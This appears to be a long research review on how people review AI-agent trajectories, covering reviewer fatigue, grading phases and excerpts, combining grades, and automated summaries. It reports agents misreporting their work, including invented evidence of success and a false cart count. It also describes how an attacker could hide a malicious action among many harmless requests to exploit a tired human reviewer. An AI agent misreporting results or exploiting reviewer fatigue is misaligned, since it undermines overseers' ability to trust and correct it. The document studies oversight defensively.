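Several whole-video scores fell outside the 95 percent interval for the average score of the same video's clips. Kelly and colleagues infer that limited attention affects scores more than real changes in skill do, and suggest that measurement noise may be two to three times as large as real variation. They cite research in which people watching online lectures lost attention after about six minutes.

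The data do not support that inference. The two-to-three-times figure appears to compare how much workers differ in general generosity with how much the minutes differ. A worker who scores every clip three points too low may still be paying full attention. The workers also watched one minute at a time, so difficulty concentrating for 15 minutes can't have caused the differences between workers.

The gap between whole-video and clip scores has several other possible causes. The whole-video ratings came from a company that sells crowd assessments, and the researchers collected the clip ratings three months later. The workers, instructions and pay may all have differed. Kelly and colleagues also had no confidence intervals for the whole-video scores, so an outlying score may have been imprecise.

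Choosing videos from the top and bottom fifths creates another problem, because a very high score is usually partly luck and a second score tends to be closer to the average. Suppose the 343 videos average 21 points and their scores have a reliability of 0.70. A video that first scored 22.5 would score 22.05 on average the second time (21 + 0.70 × 1.5). This regression to the mean would occur even if every worker concentrated perfectly on every video.

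Kelly and colleagues also suggest, plausibly, that workers who watch a whole video may remember its best or worst events most strongly. If those events influence the whole-video score, a video's highest or lowest clip score should help predict it even after accounting for the average clip score. The clip scores could be used to test this, but twelve videos are too few to do this well.

The researchers did not vary how tired the workers were. The random order of the clips might still allow a partial check for fatigue, because a worker could see minute 12 of the operation first and minute 3 last. If each worker had a different order, the researchers could add each clip's position in the worker's sequence to the model and see whether scores changed as the worker went on. If all the workers had the same shuffled order, the researchers could not separate the effect of a clip's position from the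 effect of its content.

### Direct evidence from surgical videos

No surgical study appears to have varied how long reviewers had been grading and then measured their accuracy, but researchers have varied the length of the video. In *A comparative analysis of video-based surgical assessment*, Barnhill, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) edited videos of 18 general surgery operations in four ways and had a crowd grade all 72 versions. Across the four edits, median length ranged from 4 minutes 35 seconds to 10 minutes 35 seconds, but median score ranged only from 15.7 to 16.0.

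This is weak evidence against a fatigue effect, because the versions contained different footage and tired raters could give the same average score while being worse at telling good surgeons from bad ones. Ten minutes is also much shorter than the three-and-a-half-hour operations in the oesophagus study.

Crowds' bias towards faster videos does not require fatigue, but it could make reviewers' severity appear to drift if they speed up their videos towards the end of a day. A surgical team could prevent this by fixing the playback speed, or could at least record the speed.

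### Mammograms and spoken English tests

Breast cancer screening provides much larger samples. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed decisions by 360 experts on mammograms from more than a million women in England. As experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of at least 20 minutes, cancer detection did not fall significantly. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

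The order of the cases does not explain this. In one arm of the trial behind the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. Their sensitivity (d′) did not change appreciably while their decision threshold (c) rose, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the pattern to a shift in threshold. In the terms used above, this is a drift in severity, not a decline across the session. A short break reversed it only partly.

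A modest decline in detection is still possible. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 195 women, that compounds to a fall of about 7 percent, with an interval from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study in which detection fell by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases.

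Longer sessions appeared to harm the grading of spoken English. In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 raters on four schedules as they scored about 14,000 recorded answers from an English test. Of these, 5,446 had a "true" score assigned in advance, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. Raters on shorter shifts or in shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate, more consistent and more productive. Those who worked six hours in three two-hour sessions did best.

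The results may differ partly because the screening experts decided how long to look at each image and when to rest, while the raters worked set shifts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that setting one's own pace protects attention, as does searching an image that stays on screen rather than watching for a brief signal on a radar display.

A reviewer of an agent trajectory can usually set the pace and scroll back, so by analogy the decline across a session may be small. But the experts spent a median of 36 seconds on each woman's mammograms, while reviewers have needed 20 to 40 minutes for one trajectory. The screening data are therefore weak evidence about whether attention lasts to the end of a single long trajectory.

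### Drift among people who review agents

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers described becoming less careful with practice. They reported clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. These are recollections, and nobody measured how many bad requests the developers approved.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for seven months as they made 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between people's first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

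This drift happened over months, so short breaks would not fix it. It may also be justified. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation because reviewers commented less as they approved more, but reviewers would also do this if the code had improved. They acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly and that the agents may have improved. Giving reviewers some old pull requests again, without telling them, would help distinguish the two explanations because the quality of those pull requests could not have changed.

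The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues found no decline over a single session, although smartwatch measurements suggested that participants' physical arousal was falling. However, the experiment had only six tasks, and the feedback between the two rounds may have outweighed any loss of attention.

### A simulated limit on oversight

Many agents pause before a risky action and wait for a person to approve it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if each request tires the reviewer. After ℓ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

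r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of them at request 50, and only one in five from request 65 onwards.

A program called a guard gives each action a risk score and sends any that score above a threshold to the reviewer. If the threshold is high, dangerous actions run without review. If it is low, the reviewer gets too many requests and starts to approve dangerous ones. Turan simulated this trade-off with 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which should have been blocked or sent for approval.

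| Requests before tiring (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, more review therefore makes the simulated system less safe. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions for review and C is 25, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40 percent chance of approval.

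None of these figures measures human fatigue. Turan chose the shape of the curve and was the only person to label the actions. The three "reviewers" whose agreement the paper reports (Fleiss' kappa 0.52) were a language model playing three roles. Turan discloses all this and calls for a study with people.

The high failure rate under full review follows almost directly from the assumed curve. If C is 25 and the dangerous actions are spread evenly among the 125 actions, the reviewer would miss 52 percent of them by the formula alone, close to the 57 percent in the simulation.

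The model also leaves out recovery. If C is 50 and the reviewer handles the 125 actions in three sittings of about 42, fully rested each time, they would miss nothing by the same formula. The argument for sending fewer requests therefore applies equally to taking breaks or adding a second reviewer, and the choice among these options depends on how quickly people recover. The formula also does not cover sound actions that a tired reviewer rejects, so it cannot distinguish lost attention from growing leniency.

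Applying the model to trajectories requires a further assumption about what causes fatigue. Turan counts every request as one unit of effort. But if reading causes the fatigue, one 400-step trajectory might tire a reviewer more than dozens of simple approvals.

### A study that found no fatigue

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested human judges and found no change in their choices over a session. The 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons, each time reading two short opinion pieces and choosing the one they thought a human had written. All the writers had access to an AI chatbot, but some had been warned that a detection tool would scan their work. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87 percent of early comparisons, 45.74 percent of middle ones and 46.03 percent of late ones.

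The percentages are steady, but this test could hardly have detected fatigue. The judges' overall preference was only about four points away from chance, so completely losing the ability to tell the pieces apart would have moved the figure by only about four points. That is less than the margin of error on a difference between two thirds, which is more than five points with roughly 670 comparisons in each. Judges also made only about eight comparisons each, and anyone who got tired could leave. Only 76 of the 315 sessions started were completed.

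Turan's simulation and Tabach's experiment are therefore compatible. The simulation assumes a steep decline after 10 to 50 requests, and most of Tabach's judges stopped before that point.

### A design that would isolate fatigue

A useful experiment would vary separately where an error falls in the trajectory and when the reviewer reads that trajectory. Suppose an agent cleans five unrelated customer files in one run and makes the blank-email mistake in one of them. Because the files don't depend on one another, researchers could create one version with the faulty file first and another with it last. They would assign each reviewer one version at random, and place it at random near the start or end of the session. The detection rates might look like this:

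| Place of the error in the run | Run read at the start of the session | Run read at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 45% |
| Late | 50% | 35% |

In this invented result, detection falls by 10 points when the error moves to the end of the run, which would indicate that vigilance declines within an item. Detection falls by 15 points when the run moves to the end of the session, which would indicate a decline across the session, provided that reviewers did not also become more lenient. To check for leniency, the researchers would need error-free runs at both ends of the session so they could calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) for each end.

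Reviewers also learn as they work, which could hide fatigue. To separate the two effects, the experiment could give a random half of the reviewers a long break in the middle. A break should restore attention but leave most of what they have learned, so better performance after it would point to fatigue. Visible failures should be equally common at every stage, because they may briefly renew attention.

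Hidden repeats would measure drift in severity. A reviewer would grade the same trajectories twice, some days apart, with names and other surface details changed to make them harder to recognise. Consistently lower second grades would mean the reviewer has become harsher, while changes in both directions would mean the reviewer is inconsistent. Educational testing has a similar practice, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) examines ways to compare scores given to the same answers on two occasions.

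Randomising the order also lets researchers test for contrast by comparing the grades of runs that followed a good run with those of runs that followed a bad one. To test the effect of memorable moments, researchers could randomly assign reviewers from one pool to grade either whole trajectories or their parts, during the same week and with the same instructions. This would avoid the three-month gap and the change of crowd in the robotic surgery study.

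The planted errors should be as rare as real ones, or at least equally frequent throughout the session. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model of visual search in which people who seldom find a target search for less time and become more reluctant to report one. Reviewers who encountered an error in every other run might stay more alert than in ordinary work.

The main obstacle is the amount of reviewer time required. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 60 to 45 percent with 80 percent power takes about 170 faulty runs at each end of the session, assuming independent readings. At half an hour per run, reviewing all 340 would take 170 hours, and adding an equal number of sound runs would double that. A project that already employs reviewers could start with less extra work by randomising the order of the trajectories and recording when reviewers open and finish each one.

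## Dividing a long record into phases and grading excerpts

A reviewer could grade a 400-step trajectory phase by phase with breaks in between, or grade only an excerpt, rather than read it all in one sitting. Grading by phase is easier to defend if reviewers agree on where each phase begins, while grading an excerpt depends on whether it is representative of the rest. Researchers have studied both questions in some detail for surgery, but there is little evidence for agents.

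### Where surgeons place the boundaries

In *The preliminary stage in developing an artificial intelligence algorithm*, the wrist-fracture study, nine annotators disagreed sharply about two parts of the operation even though kappa was at least 87 percent for every video. Eight hand surgeons and an AI researcher, whose annotations served as the reference, each annotated every video three times in a shuffled order. Their written protocol defined five phases and gave a visual cue for the start of each, such as the first appearance of the scalpel.

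One disagreement was over the optional sub-phase in which the surgeon repositions the metal plate. Three of the nine annotators never marked it, and two others marked it in only two of their three attempts. The annotators' training video did not include this sub-phase, and it looks much like the first insertion of the plate.

The other concerned the start of the verification phase, which differed from the reference by three and a half minutes on average in one video. The surgeon had replaced a screw while checking the result. The AI researcher counted this as part of verification, but most of the others counted it as fixation and started verification afterwards. They had a good case, because under the protocol verification began after the surgeon last touched those screws.

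Kappa stays high despite such disagreements because it compares the labels moment by moment, and most moments are far from any disputed boundary. Suppose two people divide a 60-minute operation into five phases, and one of them marks each phase as 12 minutes long. If the other places one boundary three and a half minutes later, they still agree on 56.5 of the 60 minutes. Chance agreement is 20 percent, so kappa is (0.942 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.93. If their only disagreement is that one person misses a one-minute optional phase, kappa is 0.98.

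The same team had already asked surgeons how they would divide this operation. *Preliminary stage in the development of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (2023) describes a survey sent to 3,229 surgeons, of whom 100 answered every question. They identified between 3 and 10 phases in the same video. For most phases, more than two-thirds chose the same starting cue as the researchers. The exceptions were verification and the positioning of the proximal screws, the two phases that the annotators later confused. The response rate of 3 percent is too low to conclude much about surgeons in general, but the results suggest that the boundary between these two phases is unclear even to people who know the operation well.

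Agreement looks better for gallbladder removal, which follows a fairly fixed order. In *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Golany, Aides and colleagues, 2022), two surgeons labelled each video and agreed on 90 percent of frames. That figure excludes 77 of the 448 videos, which the researchers dropped because the surgeons agreed on less than 80 percent of frames. Including them would bring the average down to 88 percent or less. The average would not change much, but a project that needs to grade every operation can't drop the one in six that is hardest to divide into phases.

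Operations on the colon and rectum are a closer match for agent trajectories because their phases can recur and change order. *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science* (Maier-Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) covers 30 of these operations, and the median number of phase changes ranged from 14 to 20 across the types of operation. Five surgeons labelled the phase at 300 randomly chosen moments, using a minute of video around each one and the whole recording if needed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. The person who had originally labelled the videos matched their own earlier labels with a kappa of 0.83, so some of the disagreement between surgeons probably comes from individual surgeons labelling inconsistently.

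### How much context a reviewer needs

*Surgeons vs. Computer Vision* (Mezzina, De Backer and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people recognise a phase from only a fragment of an operation. The 100 participants were medical students, surgical trainees and consultants in urology. Each saw 17 moments from one robotic partial nephrectomy, an operation that removes a tumour and leaves the rest of the kidney. They picked the phase from a list of 15, first using still images and then using the ten seconds of video leading up to each image.

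| Group | Correct from a still image | Correct from a 10-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Surgical trainees | 41.5% | 52.9% |
| Consultants | 41.2% | 53.2% |

Random guessing would give about 7 percent. Every group did better with clips, though practice may explain part of the gain because the clips always came second and showed the same moments. Computer models also improved with ten seconds of context, but only from 54.9 to 58.8 percent. A model with access to a much longer stretch of the operation reached about 61 percent.

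Consultants were the most confident, but confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any group. A project therefore can't assume reviewers will know which of their phase labels need a second look. Comparing two people's labels would be a better way to find doubtful ones.

The researchers also left out moments close to a phase change, which made the test easier in one respect than finding the boundaries. Some participants still complained that clips fell between phases. One asked whether removing a loop from around a blood vessel belonged to "unclamping" or to "instrument removal". Someone who had watched the operation from the start would presumably do much better than 53 percent.

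Reviewers who grade an excerpt of an agent's trajectory probably need to see some of what came before it. A reviewer who starts at step 212 may see the agent delete a folder without knowing whether the folder held temporary files or the user's only copy of something.

### Phases in an agent's run

A phase in a trajectory is a stretch of steps with one sub-goal, but agents do not always finish one sub-goal before starting another. Suppose an agent fixing a bug discovers at step 40 that a package is missing, spends 15 steps installing it, and returns to the bug. Reviewers can handle this interruption as the colorectal surgeons did, by reusing a phase's label when the phase resumes. If the agent then starts a long test and edits the documentation while the test runs, the two sub-goals overlap, and it is easier to label each step with the sub-goal it serves than to look for a boundary.

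Agents also backtrack. Gao and colleagues' automatic tool in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* divides a run into sessions and summarises each one. It divided one failed 16-turn bug fix into a search, two separate dead ends, the discovery of the right file, and a final stretch of patching and submitting. Treating each dead end as a phase helps a reviewer separate abandoned work from work that affected the result. But Gao and colleagues measured human agreement on sentence labels, which does not show that people would place these boundaries in the same places.

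Two other schemes also use a language model to divide the record. *HISR* (2026), which uses the segments to train agents, tells the model to start a new segment when the agent's intention or strategy changes or something important happens in its surroundings. It also asks for at least four segments whenever possible, so the number of phases depends partly on the instructions. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) groups consecutive actions that serve one intention and keeps only the first and last screenshots of each group. Those screenshots may be enough for an agent looking up its past experience, but a reviewer who saw only them could miss an email the agent sent in between.

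Teams should check such labels before relying on them. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person and a language model labelled what an agent was doing at each of 56 steps. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. These labels describe kinds of behaviour, not phases, and a step can have several, but a model that divides a run by the agent's intentions has to make similar judgments.

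In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, Wei (2026) requires a coding agent to mark the start of each phase by stating its new hypothesis about the cause of a problem, for example that a program ignores time zones. The phase lasts as long as the agent works on that hypothesis. Half of the phases had fewer than ten tool calls, but one in ten had 37 or more.

Wei then removed these declarations from 13 trajectories and tried to find the 40 boundaries from the commands and their outputs. Wei placed 62 marks, which matched 24 of the boundaries (60 percent) to within one step, compared with 11.5 for marks placed at random. About 60 percent of Wei's marks were false alarms. Wei's result was close to chance by two standard measures that penalise extra marks more heavily. A rule of starting a new phase after each software test did no better than random marks.

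An experienced programmer might have done better, since Wei did not know the code well. But Wei had also designed the scheme, and chose the main measure after seeing the results. Because Wei was the only annotator, the test didn't measure whether two people would agree with each other. Still, the test suggests that people who read an ordinary log will often disagree with the agent about when its reasoning changed direction.

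Precise boundaries may not matter much if the aim is only to split the reading into manageable portions. Wei asked a model to match blocks of actions to the hypotheses behind them. The model correctly matched 49.5 percent of blocks that followed the agent's declared phases and 43.1 percent of equal-length blocks, compared with 20.8 percent by chance. The declared phases were more coherent, but equal-length blocks kept much of the structure and are easy to make from any log.

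Phase boundaries matter more when each phase gets its own grade. In the wrist video, one reviewer would have graded the screw replacement under verification and another under fixation. Their grades for both phases could then differ even if they agreed on how well the surgeon did it. A project can avoid this by giving every reviewer the same boundaries before grading starts.

Whoever sets the boundaries between phases needs a rule based on visible events. *A Standardized Temporal Segmentation Framework and Annotation Resource Library in Robotic Surgery* (Mlambo, Shields and colleagues, 2025) defines each segment by its purpose and by contact between a tool and its target. For example, dissecting the gallbladder off the liver starts when a dissecting tool first touches the gallbladder for that purpose. For an agent, "saving the results" might start with the first command that writes to an output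 file. Mlambo and colleagues advise using their finest level of division sparingly because it takes more work and makes annotators less consistent.

### Excerpts and full-length videos

Barnhill and colleagues gave a crowd 72 videos, made by editing the critical portion of each of 18 operations in four ways. Two of the methods involved an editor's judgment, and two kept a fixed number of seconds from every minute.

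| Edit | Median length (min:s) | Median score | Difference from custom edit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom edit | 6:20 | 15.7 | – |
| Condensed version | 10:35 | 15.8 | +0.33 (−0.05 to 0.70) |
| First 20 seconds of every minute | 9:09 | 16.0 | +0.40 (0.15 to 0.66) |
| First 10 seconds of every minute | 4:35 | 15.8 | +0.29 (0.04 to 0.55) |

The four sets of scores did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.65). The last column comes from a more sensitive analysis of individual videos, in which the two mechanical edits scored slightly higher. Differences this small would rarely matter. But all four versions were edits, so the comparison does not show how the crowd would have scored complete operations. Crowds also tend to give most videos middling scores. The middle half of the scores for the custom edit lay between 14.4 and 16.2, and a crowd that scores everything at about 15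 will produce similar medians for almost any edit.

In *Concordance Between Expert and Nonexpert Ratings of Condensed Video-Based Trainee Operative Performance* (Scully, Deal and colleagues, 2020), thirteen surgeons rated full and condensed videos of six operations by trainees. The study used a crossed design, which lets researchers separate the effect of condensing the videos from differences between reviewers. On four rating scales, converted to a common unit, condensing the videos changed the average rating by between −0.13 and +0.13, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

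To find out whether excerpts can replace full videos, researchers have to compare the two scores for each operation, because the averages can match even when the individual scores differ. Suppose five operations score 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 when surgeons watch them in full, and 18, 16, 14, 12 and 10 when they watch excerpts. Both averages are 14, but the operation with the highest score on full video has the lowest score on excerpts.

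In *Development and validation of GLVS (Generic Laparoscopic Video Scoring System)*, Khazali, Bachi and colleagues (2023) compared scores for full recordings (median length 31 minutes) and four-minute versions of 17 gynaecological operations. Two experts scored both versions of each operation, then scored them all again at least three weeks later.

| Comparison | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
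| Short against full version, first round (ICC) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Short against full version, second round (ICC) | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Full version in both rounds (ICC) | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Average advantage of the short version, first round | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Average advantage of the short version, second round | 4.9 points | 7.8 points |

Khazali and colleagues emphasise an ICC of 0.86 between short and full versions, but that figure compares averages of four scores. For one score from one expert, the range was 0.37 to 0.79. The use of excerpts only partly explains the lower values. In the first round, expert 1's scores for short and full versions matched about as well as that expert's two scores for the same full video.

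The full-length scores are also a poor standard because the experts could fast-forward. They spent 139 and 93 minutes on nearly ten hours of footage and may have skipped different parts. In the first round, their scores did not agree at all for the full versions (ICC −0.24) but agreed fairly well for the short ones (0.64). In the second round, agreement was higher for the full versions (0.60) than for the short ones (0.38), so 17 videos were probably too few to show which format gives more consistent grades.

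The short versions scored 5 to 10 points higher on the 100-point scale in all four comparisons. Khazali and colleagues report that none of these differences was significant, but three of their four tests did not account for each pair of scores coming from the same operation. For expert 2's second round, a rough paired calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.01. The short versions probably scored higher because the surgeons had edited them for an examination and could leave out their mistakes. For the same reason, an agent should not choose which of its steps a reviewer reads.

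Surgeons can grade very short excerpts consistently if each excerpt shows one well-defined action. In *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, four surgeons rated 949 excerpts of a surgeon applying a clip during gallbladder removal. The excerpts averaged 15 seconds, and the ICC was 0.79. This agreement doesn't show how well the grades reflect performance in the rest of the operation. The oesophagectomy study provides better evidence on that point. Experts' scores for excerpts correlated at 0.76 with their scores for full-length recordings, though the interval was very wide.

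### What a sample of steps can miss

The surgical studies of excerpts mostly concern quality scores. An agent's run can fail because of one step, and the risk of missing that step is easy to calculate. If a reviewer reads a randomly chosen fraction f of the steps, and the run contains m decisive errors at independent places, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^m

| Decisive errors in the run | Chance that one-third of the steps includes at least one |
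|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

A one-third sample leaves out a single decisive error two times in three. Even when the sample includes the error, the reviewer may not notice it. If reviewers recognise 40 percent of the silent errors they read, roughly the rate at which people fixed them in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the chance of catching a single one falls from 33 to 13 percent.

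Reviewers can catch some errors only if they see two separate steps. In the customer-file run, the remark that 250 customers had no email address appeared in step 1, and the faulty deletion happened in step 2. If those two steps were far apart in a longer run, a random sample of one third of the steps would include both only about 11 percent of the time.

Reviewers who read only the end of a run can miss the error that decided its outcome. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run had 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong place and saw no error until step 23. A reviewer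 who read steps 8 to 20 would have seen competent work on the website's pages.

Two people reviewed every failed run for that study, and their kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. This is some evidence that people can agree on where a run went wrong. But both worked from the same draft by a language model, which probably raised their agreement.

Excerpts work much better for quality scores. Suppose 60 of a run's 300 steps, or 20 percent, are wasteful. A random sample of 100 steps will usually give an estimate between 14 and 26 percent, which is accurate enough for most five-point scales. In practice, a reviewer would need to read several short stretches because isolated steps are hard to understand. The estimate would then be less precise if the wasteful steps came in clusters.

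Excerpts can also help estimate how often an agent fails. If 30 of 300 runs each contain one decisive error, reviewers who read a random third of every run, and recognise the errors they read, should find about 10 of them. Multiplying by three then gives a fair estimate of the total. The other 20 or so faulty runs would look clean, so the excerpts would be a poor basis for approving any particular run.

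A reviewer may be able to judge the outcome without the whole trajectory, but needs the right evidence, such as the finished file and the user's request. Random steps from the middle cannot replace these. When a rule applies throughout the task, an excerpt can show that the agent broke it, but not that the agent always followed it. A reviewer needs access to the full record to find an unknown error, but can judge the severity of a known one from the steps around it and any later steps that depended on it or repaired it.

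### Combining grades for phases

Once reviewers have graded each phase, someone has to turn the grades into one result. The three invented runs below have the same average.

| Run | Grades for four phases | Mean | Minimum | Lasting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works steadily | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Follows a wrong lead, then corrects itself | 5, 1, 5, 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Works well, then overwrites the only copy of a file | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes |

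The mean is the same for all three runs. The minimum separates the first run from the other two, but it can't distinguish a run that took a detour from one that lost a file. A veto can, because it fails any run that causes a specified kind of harm, regardless of its other grades.

Examiners have long argued about similar rules. In compensatory scoring, good parts of an examination can make up for bad ones, while conjunctive scoring requires a pass in every part. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable, although many educators in healthcare believe that students should have to pass each paper. Compensatory scoring has this advantage because averaging cancels some of the errors in the separate grades, whereas under a conjunctive rule one mistaken fail is enough to fail the whole examination.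 If a reviewer correctly passes each of eight sound phases 95 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a sound run passes all eight only 66 percent of the time.

Requiring a pass on every part of an assessment can fail most candidates. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 surgical trainees completed eight stations. Nine reached the overall pass mark, and the same number passed when they also had to pass at least half of the stations, but only one trainee passed all eight.

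The minimum also depends on how finely someone divides an agent's run. If every phase deserves the same grade but a reviewer's grades have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the lowest grade will be about 0.5 points too low on average with four phases and 0.9 points too low with sixteen. Long runs, which have more phases, would look worse than short ones of the same quality. The minimum is more useful for choosing which phase to read again than as a final grade.

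Clinical examiners also use vetoes. *Development and Evaluation of a Proficiency-based and Simulation-based Surgical Skills Training* describes a test that students failed immediately if they made a critical error, such as not returning sharp instruments to the table. In *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, health workers in Nigeria who were learning to insert a contraceptive device needed at least 80 percent on the ordinary steps and 100 percent on the critical ones.

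The mixed rule seems to fit agents best. It uses a mean to grade quality and a short list of critical errors to decide the verdict. The list would include deleting data that nobody can recover and inventing evidence of success. Zhao and colleagues found invented evidence in 26 percent of failed runs. The list would leave out ordinary mistakes, because 71 percent of successful runs in the same study had recovered from at least one error, and a veto for any error would have failed most of the successful runs.

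A veto rule, which fails a run for any error on a list, does not depend on phase boundaries, since overwriting a file is equally serious in any phase. But a single mistaken judgment can fail a sound run. If the list has ten errors and a reviewer wrongly reports each one in 1 percent of sound runs, about 10 percent of sound runs will fail, so a second reviewer should confirm a veto before it counts. Somebody must also check the entire record for the listed errors before a run can pass, even if excerpts were enough for the quality score.

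## Whether automated summaries help or bias reviewers

Before passing a run, a reviewer has to check its whole record for critical errors, which can take half an hour or more. A machine-written summary could show reviewers where to look, but they could also trust it and look less carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Anchoring is a related effect, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgment towards it even if they go on to check.

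Automation bias can occur without a summary. In a preliminary study of 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible output from AI agents without evaluating it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. A summary could make this worse by giving people something easier to read than the record, but it could also help by drawing attention to a step they would have skipped.

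### Four kinds of aid

People use the word "summary" for several quite different aids. The table shows what four of them might look like for the customer-file run, in which the agent deleted the records of 249 real customers and overwrote the original file.

| Aid | Example | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index for navigation | "1: opens file. 2: deletes rows. 3: writes file. 4: counts repeats." | The reviewer reaches the deletion quickly | It may leave out a step that matters |
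| Narrative of each phase | "The agent removed 389 duplicates and confirmed that none remained." | The reviewer sees how the steps fit together | It repeats the agent's own false description |
| List of suspected errors | "Step 3 overwrote the original file." | The reviewer goes straight to a critical error | The reviewer may confirm it and stop looking |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | "Duplicates removed: yes. Original unchanged: no. Assumes that rows with the same email are the same customer." | The reviewer sees the assumption behind the faulty deletion | The "yes" is a verdict that nobody has checked |

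These examples mislead by omission, by framing or by giving a verdict first. Omissions are the hardest for a reviewer to notice. A reviewer can check a false statement against the record, but nothing prompts them to look for what the summary left out.

A single word can change how a summary frames an action. "Removed 389 duplicates" presents the agent's claim that the rows were duplicates as fact, while "deleted 389 rows" describes only the deletion. An index contains little interpretation, so it leaves less room for misleading framing, although it will be wrong wherever the phase boundaries are wrong. A checklist leaves more room for misleading framing because somebody has to decide what the task required and whether the agent did it.

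### Looking up facts in a record

There is fairly good evidence that a better display helps people find information. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timing into different views. Eight participants each answered questions about two agent runs, using the new display for one and an existing dashboard for the other. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80 percent with the dashboard.

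The accuracy gain is less certain than the time saving, because one score of 50 percent pulled down the dashboard's average. Participants also answered factual questions, such as where the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, with the quiz indicating where to look. Reviewers need such facts but must also interpret them. In the customer-file run, a reviewer could quickly find which file the agent wrote at step 3 and still not realise that the user wanted to keep that file unchanged.

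### The three Magentic-UI studies

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell when an agent's answer was wrong. It used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser under a person's supervision. The system's standard display lists each step and inserts a short summary after each group of steps. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

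In the first study, participants used the standard display while the agent worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

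This study tested the person and the agent together, and nobody did the tasks without the summaries. It therefore shows that people can miss important errors despite a detailed display, but not that the summaries caused them to miss those errors. The display may have contributed in one case. A participant ordering a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

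The second study compared three ways to condense the record of a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations linking its claims to screenshots. A checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed, for example that someone buying a museum membership did not want guest passes. The published percentages imply that participants judged three answers with each aid, two of them wrong.

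| Aid | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but each aid came with different tasks, so the two wrong answers in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to recognise. It also led the flowchart by only six judgments. Participants spent more time with the checklist and went back to the original log eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so the extra reading may have helped as much as the checklist did.

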